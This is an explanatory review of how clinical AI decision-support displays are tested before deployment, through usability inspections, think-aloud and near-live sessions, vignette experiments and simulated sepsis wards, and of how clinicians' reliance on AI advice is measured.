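# Human factors and simulation testing of clinical AI interfaces before deployment

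## What is tested, and what the test is meant to foresee

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice. It may apply a fixed rule, such as alerting when a blood value crosses a threshold, or use a machine learning model trained on past patients' records. It affects the patient only through a person who looks at a screen and decides what to do. Human factors engineering means designing and testing equipment around what its users can see, understand and do in the place where they use it. For clinical AI, much of this work consists of watching clinicians use a display before it reaches the ward and predicting from that how they will act with real patients.

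These tests take several forms. In a think-aloud session, users say what they are thinking while they work through tasks. In a vignette experiment, clinicians make decisions about written or on-screen cases, usually with randomly varied advice. In a high-fidelity simulation, clinicians work in a staged clinical setting with a mannequin, monitors and scripted colleagues. Reader studies, which are used in imaging, have clinicians interpret a prepared set of scans with and without the AI.

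### Between a correct model and a good decision

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall so low that organs fail. Intensive care doctors treat the low pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Nobody knows the best dose of either for a particular patient, which is one reason AI developers are working on the problem. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, used a display of AI dose recommendations in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. A screen near the bed shows the recommended rates for the coming hour, with fluid in millilitres per hour and noradrenaline, a vasopressor, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min).

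If the recommendation is right, the doctor may still be too busy with another patient to open the screen, or may have it in front of her and not notice the advice. Both are non-use. She may also misread the advice, taking 0.05 for 0.5 or an hourly rate for a total. If she reads it correctly but decides otherwise, that is an override and, because the advice was right, a case of under-reliance. If the recommendation is wrong and she follows it, that is over-reliance, which many researchers call automation bias. Non-use and override look the same in the prescribing record, where the dose differs from the recommended one, but they call for different remedies. A display that nobody opens needs to fit better into the doctors' working day, while one that they read and reject may need better advice or better reasons for it.

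The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes a similar chain in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), in which a user may fail to perceive, read, interpret, understand or act on information from the device. Broadly, a use error is a user's action, or missed action, that leads to a result the maker did not intend. The 2016 guidance counts it as a use error only if the result also differed from what the user expected, was not caused solely by device failure, and did or could cause harm. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. FDA revised the guidance on 3 August 2026. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, reports that the new text brings the definitions closer to international standards but leaves the process largely unchanged.

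This idea of use error fits a misread dose well, but it is a rather poor fit for reliance on a model's advice. A manufacturer that tells doctors to use their own judgement has, in a sense, expected every override. When a doctor follows a wrong recommendation, the model's failure is at least part of the cause. An interface can therefore pass a test for use errors, with every number legible and every button in the right place, while it may still be unclear whether doctors will tell good advice from bad.

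### How researchers measure reliance

Reliance is how far a clinician's decision follows the advice. Where the only choice is to follow or not, two error rates describe it: the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians follow, and the share of right recommendations that they reject. Neither rate means much alone, since a doctor who rejects every recommendation would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. In the Imperial College simulation, where a third of the recommendations were deliberately unsafe, physicians let 17% of the unsafe recommendations stand and would have stopped 29% of the safe ones. If the same rates held on a ward where 50 in 1,000 recommended doses were unsafe, doctors would let through eight or nine unsafe doses and reject about 275 safe ones. Under-reliance would be much more common there than over-reliance, though not necessarily more harmful.

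Doses allow a finer measure, because a doctor can go part of the way. The researcher asks for a dose before the advice appears (the initial estimate), shows the advice, and asks again (the final estimate). Festor and colleagues, who credit the formula to Yaniv and co-workers, then calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

In an invented example, a physician plans to set noradrenaline at 0.10 mcg/kg/min, the screen recommends 0.30, and she settles on 0.15. The weight is (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way to the recommended dose. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 if she overshoots it. It is undefined when her planned dose equals the recommended one, and when the two are close,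 a small adjustment can produce a very large weight.

The weight also doesn't account for the quality of the advice. If the recommended dose of 0.30 is dangerous for this patient, a weight of 0.25 looks like healthy scepticism, even though the physician has raised her dose by half. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in weight between safe and unsafe advice, although their physicians stopped the unsafe advice far more often. The formula also needs an initial estimate, which is seldom available in ordinary ward work because the recommendation is usually on the screen before the doctor has chosen a dose.

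Both error rates depend on someone deciding beforehand which advice is wrong. In sepsis, researchers have to construct that advice. The Imperial College team used extreme under- and overdoses as the unsafe advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper, reports that in piloting, doctors from the same hospital's research group agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

 

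Extreme doses are easy to spot, and Festor and colleagues concede that using them may have inflated the stopping rate, so clinicians could miss subtler errors more often. Other teams define errors differently. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* counts a clinician's insulin dose as agreeing with an expert panel's when the two go in the same direction and differ by no more than 20%. With a 10% margin, some of the same doses would be counted as wrong.

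Counting how often doctors follow or override advice also misses the responses in between. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases each. The physicians chose from a grid of treatments, with fluid volume on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and five sepsis experts had scored every option in advance. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose that exact treatment in 26.8% of decisions. But physicians without advice chose the same treatment 8.0% of the time, so the agreement rate overstates reliance unless researchers subtract the rate in an unaided group.

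Many of the others chose a treatment one step away on the grid. When the advice was good, these choices fell from 48.7% without advice to 21.3% with it. When the advice was poor, they rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though this rise was not statistically significant. Under poor advice, neighbouring treatments were also optimal far more often than those further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation", but in a simple tally all of these decisions would count as overrides.

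### The stages from model to ward

Evaluation has a conventional order, though teams skip stages and often run formative tests while the model is still changing.

| Stage | What happens | What it can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective accuracy | Developers run the model on past patients' records | Fit between the model's output and recorded outcomes | Any clinician's response |
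| Silent trial | The model runs on live patients, and clinicians do not see its output | Accuracy on current data, late or missing inputs, how often an alert would fire | The display and what people do with it |
| Formative test | Users try a prototype during design, so that designers can find and fix problems | Advice that users miss, misread or find confusing | How often the same errors would occur in use |
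| Simulation | Clinicians decide on invented patients, on a screen or in a staged ward | Reliance and both error rates | Habits that form over months, the pull of real competing work |
| Validation test | Intended users carry out critical tasks on the finished interface | Serious use errors that remain | Benefit to patients |
| Early live evaluation | A small group uses the tool in real care | Non-use, overrides and the reasons for them, changes in workflow | A dependable estimate of the effect on outcomes |
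| Trial | Researchers compare care with and without the tool at scale | Effects on decisions and patients | Often, why the effect arose |

A silent trial tests the model but not the display, so it is not a rehearsal of the launch, though it is easy to mistake for one. If the software would have issued an alert at three in the morning, the investigators learn whether the alert was correct, but not whether the night doctor would have seen it.

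Retrospective accuracy has a similar gap, which is harder to notice because the results can look like a forecast of patient benefit. Sivaraman and colleagues first ran their model on the records of 6,928 patients, using weighted importance sampling. This method gives more weight to past patients whose doctors treated them as the model would have, and uses them to estimate how patients would fare if doctors carried out every recommendation, which the physicians in the experiment were far from doing. On an index that combines discharge outcomes with changes in severity of illness, the model's policy scored 2.97 points above that of the original clinicians (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients whose viable treatments varied widely, for whom a doctor might most want help, the model scored 1.43 points below the clinicians, with an interval wide enough to include no difference.

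Choudhury (2022), in *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that most research on clinical AI examined statistical performance and neglected ecological validity, or how well results hold in the uncontrolled setting where people will use the tool. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that did well on past data but worsened patients' outcomes once it went live.

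Simulations and vignettes close part of that gap without exposing anyone to risk. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, a vignette study, presents its method as a safety assessment for use before deployment and says the next step is to study live care and link decisions to patient outcomes. Live study starts with early, small-scale use in which the advice can already affect real patients. The 2022 DECIDE-AI reporting guideline, written by an international group of experts, covers this stage. It asks investigators to report, among other things, how often users departed from the advice and why, which errors occurred, and how users changed with experience. The group accepted that even thorough human factors work before launch will not reveal every problem in live use. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of AI in cancer treatment, urges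 teams not to wait until they have established predictive accuracy before documenting how clinicians review, override or act on recommendations.

### What it would mean to predict behaviour on the ward

A test can correctly predict the direction of an effect, its size, or the ranking of several designs, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others. The direction is right if a display that improves decisions in the test also improves them on the ward. The size is right if a gain of nine percentage points in the test is a gain of about nine points on the ward. The ranking is right if the best design in the test is also the best on the ward, even if the absolute figures differ.

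The sepsis experiment shows how a model's performance can differ from that of even the first people who try it. Sivaraman and colleagues compared three displays, which showed one recommended treatment, a short list of options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. They also calculated how often decisions would have been optimal if physicians had always followed the advice.

| Display | Optimal decisions if physicians had always kept to the advice | Optimal decisions observed |
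|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |
| No advice | not applicable | 47.1% |

Based on the model's output alone, one would expect the single recommendation to make decisions worse than no advice, and the list of options to avoid to be the best of the three displays. When physicians used the displays, the single recommendation ranked first and the list of options to avoid ranked last, a statistically significant difference. No display differed significantly from no advice, so the experiment is better evidence of how the displays rank than of whether they improve or worsen decisions.

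Predictions from an experiment to a ward can also be wrong because the mix of right and wrong advice differs, even if doctors react to each kind in the same way. As an invented example, suppose right advice raises the share of good decisions by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 20. In a test where 50% of the advice is wrong, the net effect is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 points. On a ward where 10% of the advice is wrong, it is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7 points.

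By contrast, if doctors open the display for only 40% of patients, and for no particular kind of patient, the 7-point gain shrinks to 2.8 points but remains a gain. Non-use can still change which design ranks higher. A rival display that produces a 9-point gain when opened, but is opened for only 20% of patients, yields 1.8 points overall, less than the first display's 2.8. A vignette experiment that shows the advice in every case cannot detect this effect of non-use. The calculations also assume that doctors respond to advice as they did in the test, but after months of sound recommendations they may check the next one less carefully.

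Formative and validation tests can do without most of this, because they are used first to find out whether an error can happen. FDA considers the probability of use errors very difficult to determine and tells manufacturers to give more weight to the severity of the possible harm. If two of fifteen nurses read an hourly rate as a total dose, the designers have good reason to change the label, even though nobody knows how often it would happen on a ward.

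## Expert inspection and think-aloud usability tests

Anyone who examines the screen with the right questions in mind can often spot a misleading label of that kind. Many teams therefore begin with an inspection, in which experts review the display without intended users present, and then watch clinicians work with it.

### Inspection without users

In a heuristic evaluation, a few experts check an interface against a list of general design principles, usually the ten "heuristics" of usability researcher Jakob Nielsen. These include showing users what the system is doing, letting them undo an action, and using words and conventions they know from their work. Each expert works alone at first so that they don't influence one another. They then rate the severity of each problem as 0 (not a problem), 1 (cosmetic), 2 (minor), 3 (major) or 4 (a catastrophe that the designers must fix before release).

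Cho, Keenan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Usability of a Clinical Decision Support System*, applied the method to software that gives nurses palliative care suggestions based on published evidence, not a machine learning model. Six experts, four of them from nursing, worked through two patient cases, explored the whole interface at least twice and filled in a checklist. They found that nurses could not correct a score after entering it, and that 1 on the pain scale meant severe pain, whereas it means mild pain on the scales nurses commonly use. The team rated the reversed scale a minor problem, although the nursing experts repeatedly raised it. That rating looks too low, since a nurse who reads severe pain as mild could leave a patient without relief.

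Severity ratings are opinions about consequences, and some teams rely heavily on them. Under the protocol in *Heuristic and Cognitive Walkthrough Protocols*, any device with more than one violation rated 4 is eliminated before clinicians try it.

A cognitive walkthrough follows one task at a time from a new user's point of view. The evaluator lists the actions the task requires, performs them, and asks the same questions at every step. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, an assessment of IBM's Watson for Oncology, used four questions: whether the user can identify the next step, identify the action it needs, carry out that action correctly, and understand the system's response. For example, a doctor who wants to silence an alert for two hours may know that silencing it is the next step (first question) but not recognise a small clock icon as the way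 to do so (second). If she clicks the icon and the alert vanishes, she cannot tell whether she has postponed or deleted it (fourth).

Tremoulet (2022), in *Clinical decision support for intervention reduction in neonatal patients*, tested how well people without clinical training can inspect a clinical interface. A human factors professor and three research assistants each walked through a demonstration version of T3, a system that monitors patients' vital signs, on their computers at home. T3 had a new tool that checks newborns against care protocols and suggests steps such as taking a baby off the ventilator. The evaluators answered three standard questions at each step of several set tasks, then met to compare and rank their findings. They recommended clearer wording about which actions were possible, a visible sign that someone had snoozed a flag, and a label showing which protocol's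 data was on the screen.

A nurse could act on the wrong protocol if that label were missing, so these findings are useful, and they cost very little. Tremoulet also concluded that the tool may reduce clinicians' cognitive load, but the walkthroughs are weak evidence for this because no clinician took part. Someone without clinical training can see that a snoozed flag looks like an inactive one but can't judge whether a neonatal nurse would agree that a baby is ready to breathe unaided.

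### A think-aloud session, step by step

Researchers first recruit people who resemble the future users, which is hard because the clinicians who are easiest to reach have often helped with the design. In *Co-Designing a Clinician-Centered Video Gait Assessment System for Cerebral Palsy*, 12 of the 19 participants had sat on the project's advisory group, and the researcher running the sessions had helped to build the prototype. The team used one script and neutral prompts to limit the researcher's influence, but people who have advised on a display are already familiar with it.

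A good test task states a clinical goal, such as deciding when a patient can start a blood thinner. If the task told the doctor to open the anticoagulation tab, the researchers wouldn't learn whether the doctor could find it unprompted. At the start of the session, the facilitator explains that the software is being tested, not the participant, and may have the participant practise thinking aloud on an unrelated task. *A pilot feasibility study of human-centered design for cirrhosis care* allotted five minutes of a 45-minute session to this introduction.

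After that, the facilitator says as little as possible. Under the protocol in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a comparison of ways to explain an AI prediction, the researcher spoke only if the clinician had been silent for about ten seconds. Prompts should not reveal anything about the display. "Did you see the warning?" reveals that there is a warning, so a neutral question is better, such as "What do you think of what you are seeing?", an example from *Management of dementia risk factors by memory clinic patients and professionals*.

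The team records the screen and the user's voice, then turns the recordings into a list of problems. Usually two people code part of the material separately, resolve disagreements, write down the agreed categories and apply them to the rest. They merge duplicates and rate the severity of the remaining problems. Designers then decide what to change, weighing severity and frequency against the work involved, and test the new version. Retesting matters because a fix can introduce a new problem. Cho and colleagues brought in experts after nurses had tested a desktop prototype, because the team had since rebuilt it for the web and even small interface changes can affect usability.

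### Both methods on one tool

Patients with a traumatic brain injury are prone to blood clots in the veins. Anticoagulant drugs prevent the clots but can worsen bleeding in the brain, so it is hard to decide when to give the first dose. *Leveraging Dual Usability Methods to Evaluate Clinical Decision Support* (Rizvi, Faisal and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule-based tool for this decision at the University of Minnesota and its partner hospitals. The tool uses guideline criteria to sort patients into three levels of bleeding risk and issues seven kinds of alert, including an instruction for the doctor to cancel an anticoagulant ordered too early.

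Three evaluators carried out the heuristic evaluation: a physician with usability expertise, a hospital doctor who knew the tool's content, and an undergraduate in neuroscience. Five trauma clinicians then thought aloud in video calls of up to 90 minutes. They worked on three invented patients and nine scenarios in a test copy of Epic, the hospitals' record system.

| | Three evaluators | Five clinicians |
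|---|---|---|
| Distinct issues | 23 | 49 |
| Found by this method only | 17 | 43 |
| Cosmetic | 6 | 6 |
| Minor | 17 | 20 |
| Major | 0 | 10 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 2 |
| Caused by the test environment, unrated | 0 | 11 |

Only six of the 66 distinct issues turned up under both methods, and every major or catastrophic issue came from the clinicians. Cho and colleagues cite an estimate that three experts can find 80–90% of usability problems, but the three evaluators in Minnesota found 42% (23 of 55) of the issues that did not stem from the test environment.

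The comparison is not quite fair to the evaluators, who began with screenshots and worked throughout development while the team fixed the faults they reported. Some of those faults may have been fixed before the clinicians saw the interface, which would reduce the overlap between the two groups' findings. But screenshots probably could not have exposed the endless ordering loop that the clinicians ran into.

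The largest group of issues, 17 of the 66, concerned missing evidence. Clinicians raised 14 of these, disputing thresholds in the guideline and asking for citations. They understood the advice but doubted it, and such doubt can lead clinicians to override advice. A design team that learns of the doubt before launch can supply the evidence or reconsider the threshold.

### How many users are enough

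*Use, Usability, and Experience Testing of a Digital Health Intervention*, on a kidney disease programme, repeats a popular rule that five participants will identify 80% of usability problems. The reasoning behind such rules is a short piece of probability. Let p be the chance that a given problem trips up any one user. One user escapes it with probability 1 − p, and n users all escape it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one of them meets it is therefore

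1 − (1 − p)^n.

A problem that affects 31% of users, a commonly assumed average, has an 84% chance (1 − 0.69^5) of appearing at least once in a test with five users. A problem that affects 1% of users has only a 14% chance (1 − 0.99^15) of appearing in a test with 15 users, the customary number in validation tests for US regulators. A team would need 299 users for a 95% chance of seeing that problem. On a ward where clinicians open the display 1,000 times a month, an error in 1% of uses would happen about ten times a month.

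The formula assumes that every user has the same chance of meeting the problem and that users meet it independently of one another. The first assumption often fails for clinical groups. If a label misleads 60% of nurses and 2% of doctors, a test with five nurses has a 99% chance of revealing the problem, but a test with five doctors has only a 10% chance. In Minnesota, four of the five participants described themselves as experts with technology, so faults that trouble less confident users had less chance to appear. Colleagues who trained in the same unit may also share habits that help them all get past the same fault, in which case testing a fifth colleague adds less than the formula implies.

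The 80% rule also relies on the average frequency of a tool's problems, which overestimates how many a test will find when some problems are much rarer than others. If half of a tool's problems affect 60% of users and the other half affect 2%, the average is 31%, and the formula predicts that five users will find 84% of the problems. They would actually find about 99% of the common problems and 10% of the rare ones, or 54% overall. They would mostly miss rare problems, which in medicine may be the dangerous ones.

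Nobody knows p beforehand, either, and estimates from the test itself run high because they leave out problems that no participant met. As a rough illustration, the five Minnesota clinicians reported 108 issues, of which 49 were distinct. If each repeat came from a different person, the average issue affected 44% of them, and the formula suggests that they found about 95% of all issues. But the evaluators had listed 17 issues that no clinician mentioned, so the clinicians found 74% of the known total. Some of those 17 may never affect a real user, but there may also be faults that neither group noticed.

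Some studies do not fix the number of participants in advance. *Usability testing of a user-centered clinical decision support tool*, which concerns urinary infections in older adults, stopped recruiting when interviews no longer produced new usability issues. That is sensible for common problems, but if the remaining problems are rare, one would also expect several sessions in a row to reveal nothing new.

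A usability test can reveal an error only if its tasks allow users to make that error, regardless of the sample size. If the AI's advice is correct in every scenario, testers cannot observe over-reliance with five users or with 500.

### Thinking aloud with a machine learning display

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) used think-aloud sessions mainly to study how AI information enters a doctor's reasoning, and only secondarily to find usability faults. Sivaraman also led the experiment with the grid of sepsis treatments, but the participants here were 25 fellows, doctors in specialist training for intensive care. In a video call of 30 to 45 minutes, each made decisions on four difficult sepsis cases, three with an AI display and one without.

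The team built seven displays from one model, which finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one. Some displays recommended a treatment. Others showed what earlier doctors had done for similar patients, the predicted risk of death or of needing vasopressors, or the features that made the current patient unusual. At least two researchers coded each transcript, marking every hypothesis, uncertainty and plan. They also noted what was on the screen when the AI clearly influenced a thought.

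For one patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 fellows who saw such a display considered giving diuretics, and nine of the twelve did. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered it. Seeing the option on the screen seems to have led fellows to consider it, whatever the display said about its merits. The numbers are small (Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p of about 0.07), but the transcripts make this explanation plausible. One fellow said they would not necessarily have thought of diuretics unless the patient's breathing had worsened.

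For another patient, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, which would normally be a reason to hold back fluids, but her latest heart scan showed no such disease. Four of the five fellows who saw the flag spent extra time on the contradiction, concluded that her heart could handle more fluid, and gave it. These decisions, too, would count as overrides in a simple tally.

Participants' own accounts of the AI's influence were less dependable. Many said they agreed with the AI but denied that it had affected their decision, and Sivaraman and colleagues did not count these remarks as influence. Some of the denials were probably correct. All six fellows who saw a recommendation to wean one patient off a second vasopressor accepted it, but most participants were leaning that way whatever they saw. In the diuretics case, though, the comparison with unaided doctors suggests the AI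 had an effect that doctors might not have noticed in themselves. It is therefore worth including a few cases without the AI in a think-aloud study, even when the groups are too small for firm statistics.

### Whether speaking changes the reasoning

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can voice the thoughts they are already having without altering them, but that asking them to explain those thoughts creates new ones. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies that compared people who spoke while they worked with people who worked in silence. Plain thinking aloud had no detectable effect on accuracy, although it tended to slow people down. Explaining or describing one's thoughts improved performance. However, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) reported in *Thoughts Beyond Words*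 that speaking aloud made people worse at insight puzzles, whose solutions tend to arrive suddenly. Neither paper was about clinicians using decision support.

This evidence suggests that the instruction given to participants matters a great deal. The sepsis fellows were asked to describe their thinking as if to trainees shadowing them, which is closer to explaining than to plain thinking aloud, so they may have reasoned more carefully than they would at a bedside. Speaking aloud can't by itself explain the difference over diuretics, because the fellows without AI had the same instruction. But it could have enlarged the difference if fellows who felt obliged to comment on each item on the screen considered options they would otherwise have passed over. A third group using the AI in silence would have shown whether this happened.

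Think-aloud tests can also miss reasoning that doctors don't put into words. Experienced doctors recognise many situations immediately, and the fellows often formed their first impression automatically while reading the data. Sivaraman and colleagues observed no influence from the display of features that the patient shared with similar cases. The display may have had no effect, or it may have confirmed what doctors already thought without prompting them to comment.

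This matters little for finding a misleading label, because a doctor who misreads a dose aloud would very likely misread it silently. But it makes override rates and decision times from a think-aloud session poor predictors of those on a ward.

### Near-live sessions

A near-live session includes some of what a written case leaves out. The clinician sees an actor playing a patient, in person or on video, and uses the decision support within the record system she would have at work. She has to take a history, examine the patient, type and make decisions in whatever order the consultation allows. Because she can hardly think aloud while talking to a patient, researchers rely more on the screen recording and what she says afterwards.

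Richardson, Mishuris and colleagues (2017), in *"Think Aloud" and "Near Live" Usability Testing*, compared the two approaches with 12 primary care clinicians. The software was rule-based. An alert opened a scoring rule that estimated the risk of a streptococcal throat infection or pneumonia, and the score led to a ready-made set of orders. Both approaches produced similar comments on navigation, content and wording, but the comments on usefulness differed. Comments on the written cases mainly helped make the tool easier to use, whereas clinicians working with an acted patient expected more of it. For example, they valued the ready-made orders less because the orders would not cover everything the visit required.

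That complaint is directly relevant to non-use. A patient with a sore throat may also need a repeat prescription and a blood test, and a doctor who has to place those orders separately may decide to place all of them herself. A written case that contains only the sore throat will not reveal this problem. However, the comparison is small and qualitative, and near-live testing came second, so the sequence of testing may explain some of the difference.

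Using the real record system also has drawbacks. The 11 unrated issues in Minnesota came from the test copy of Epic, where users had to refresh the screen by hand to advance the simulated time, and laboratory and imaging reports were shorter than usual. The team had to separate these issues from faults that would also occur on a ward, and the shortened reports may have hidden other faults.

### What satisfaction scales measure

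Most of these studies end with a questionnaire. The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements, half favourable and half unfavourable, on matters such as whether the system is easy to use or needlessly complex. Users rate their agreement from 1 to 5. Each favourable statement scores the rating minus 1, each unfavourable one scores 5 minus the rating, and the sum is multiplied by 2.5 to give a total from 0 to 100. If a doctor rates every favourable statement 4 and every unfavourable one 2, the system scores 75. The Computer System Usability Questionnaire is longer, uses a seven-point scale, and has separate questions on the system's usefulness, information quality and interface quality.

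Usability questionnaires such as the System Usability Scale (SUS) record what users think of a system. Azadi and García-Peñalvo, in *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support System Functionality by Leveraging Specific Human-Computer Interaction Elements*, cite the international standard that defines usability as effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. The questionnaires mainly measure satisfaction. Five clinicians gave the brain-injury tool a SUS score of 77.5, which is conventionally considered good, although their sessions had exposed two catastrophic problems and ten major ones. The score was also imprecise because so few people took part, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.6 to 97.4.

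A high score is even weaker evidence about reliance, because no statement in the SUS covers whether the advice was right or whether the user could tell. A doctor who accepts every recommendation unread would find the software quick and easy, and might well rate it above a display that made her stop and check. *From Insights to Interface* (Arun, Dahlem and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 82.5 from five ophthalmologists for a prototype that marks suspicious areas on eye scans. The AI output was simulated, so the score could not reflect the accuracy of any diagnostic model. For predicting reliance, the average is less useful than a question from the ophthalmologist who gave the lowest score (a still respectable 72.5), who asked what the blue box on the scan was marking and whether it was always accurate.

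Averages and medians can also hide users who struggle. *Usability and Workflow Integration of a Machine Learning–Derived Neonatal Risk Predictor*, a pilot in three Kenyan hospitals, reports favourable median scores, but a minority of users found the tool difficult at first or worried about the extra documentation when patient numbers were high. Opinions can change with use. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians rated how comfortable they would be using machine learning to estimate the age of a pregnancy in their own practice. Their mean rating fell from 4.30 to 3.50 on a five-point scale after they worked with the model.

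## Experiments with written, video and simulated cases on a screen

To learn how a display changes clinicians' decisions, and not only what they think of it, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without it. Vignette experiments do this without putting patients at risk. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025), the protocol for a test of an AI assistant for ventilated patients, explains that this is useful early on because developers may need some evidence of effectiveness to justify deploying a tool but seldom have any at that stage.

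### How the design isolates the effect of a display

In the basic design, a doctor reads a case, enters a decision, sees the AI's advice and decides again. Researchers make some of the advice wrong on purpose and randomly assign each doctor to one version of the display. Suppose 100 doctors see only a recommended dose and follow 20% of the wrong doses, while another 100 also see a list of reasons and follow 30%. Both groups saw the same cases and recommended doses, so the ten-point difference comes from either the reasons or chance. A statistical test calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least that large.

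A usability test usually lacks this comparison. If four of five clinicians reject a wrong dose while thinking aloud, the team can't tell whether the display helped them or the error was obvious. Clinicians' actions and comments in such sessions can also point towards the wrong design. Earlier research, including a think-aloud study by Sivaraman and colleagues, had suggested that less prescriptive advice would leave doctors freer to reason for themselves. When the group later randomly assigned physicians to different displays, the most prescriptive one performed best.

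Random assignment can also test a single detail of a display. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues used 2,020 assessments of patient cases to compare formats for a language model's explanations to radiologists.

Asking doctors for a decision before they see the AI's advice shows who changed their mind. But a doctor who has already chosen a dose may be reluctant to change it, and a second look at the case may improve her answer even if the advice is useless. Some teams therefore skip the first decision and compare decisions made with advice to separate decisions made without it.

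### One recommendation or several options

The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues took this second approach, using the model's own weak advice instead of planted errors. The team wrote its six complex cases from real patient records. Each of the 228 physicians saw one type of display throughout, except that one randomly chosen case came without advice. These cases supplied the 225 unaided decisions for comparison.

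Physicians had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from in each case. The five experts, each with at least 15 years in intensive care, had rated these from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the AI's output. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case, and each case had one to four such options. The cases were hard even for experienced doctors, whose unaided choices covered an average of 7.7 different treatments per case.

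Physicians made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time when they saw a single recommendation and 42.9% of the time when they saw a list of options to avoid. After adjustment for differences between cases and physicians, the odds of an optimal choice were about twice as high with the recommendation (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). Physicians who saw the recommendation would have chosen optimally only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed it.

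Unaided physicians, at 47.1%, also did much better than the model, so outperforming the model does not show that physicians benefited from its advice. The advantage of the single recommendation over no advice was 9.2 percentage points (odds ratio 1.69, p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). The team had planned the study to detect odds ratios of 1.8 or more, so it could easily have missed a real but smaller benefit. The team had preregistered the full seven-point ratings as its measure of quality but later switched to the share of optimal choices, which is easier to interpret. The ratings gave consistent results.

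Sivaraman and colleagues think that a simple recommendation that clashes with a doctor's own view makes her reconsider the patient, while a list of options takes up her attention with the display itself. The written comments offer limited support for this. Seven participants said the AI had made them think harder, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Some participants who saw several options complained about contradictory suggestions presented with similar confidence.

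Physicians also showed clearer signs of over-reliance with the two kinds of list. Those given options to consider chose a listed treatment in 38.5% of decisions, up from 15.6% without advice, and were no better at using good lists than poor ones. When the list of options to avoid included good treatments, physicians chose the listed treatments 4.1% of the time, down from 15.5%.

The design of the cases may explain part of the single recommendation's success. Moving partway towards poor advice, as many physicians did, works only if the model's mistakes are small. If a model recommended large volumes of fluid for a patient who needed diuretics, a doctor who moved halfway towards that advice would do worse than one who ignored it. With only six cases, it is hard to say how often moving partway would help other patients.

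Some decisions have no intermediate option. *Just Following AI Orders*, a 2022 experiment, asked clinicians and non-experts to choose between sending medical help and sending the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no racial bias. When a biased algorithm gave them prescriptive recommendations, both groups chose the police more often in emergencies involving African-American people. A direct recommendation may therefore be safer for a dose, which a doctor can adjust, than for a choice between two actions, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

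### Colleagues, AI and explanations

Doctors may change a decision after AI advice simply because they received a suggestion, as they might after advice from a colleague. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tried to separate the effect of AI advice from that of any suggestion. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to set hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 sepsis patients each, from a pool of 24. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had prescribed, some with an AI recommendation, and some with an AI recommendation and an explanation of which patient data had most influenced it.

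| Information shown | Average difference in fluid dose from the group without advice | p | Average difference in vasopressor dose | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.872 | 0.04 mcg/kg/min | 0.201 |
| AI recommendation | 90 ml/h | 0.002 | 0.05 mcg/kg/min | 0.010 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 ml/h | 0.007 | 0.05 mcg/kg/min | 0.002 |

The 70 ml/h for colleagues' doses may overstate their influence, because the measure counts differences in either direction as positive. Doctors prescribe differently, so two groups given no advice would also differ by some amount. Only the AI's influence was statistically significant, and the explanation did not increase it.

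The colleagues' doses were real prescriptions, and they differed from the AI's in size as well as in source. Doctors may have adjusted their own doses less in response to colleagues because the colleagues' doses were closer to what they would have prescribed anyway, rather than because they trust AI more. A cleaner test would show everyone the same dose and vary only the label. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that varied the label on advice about chest X-rays. Experts were more confident when they believed the advice came from an AI, but no more accurate.

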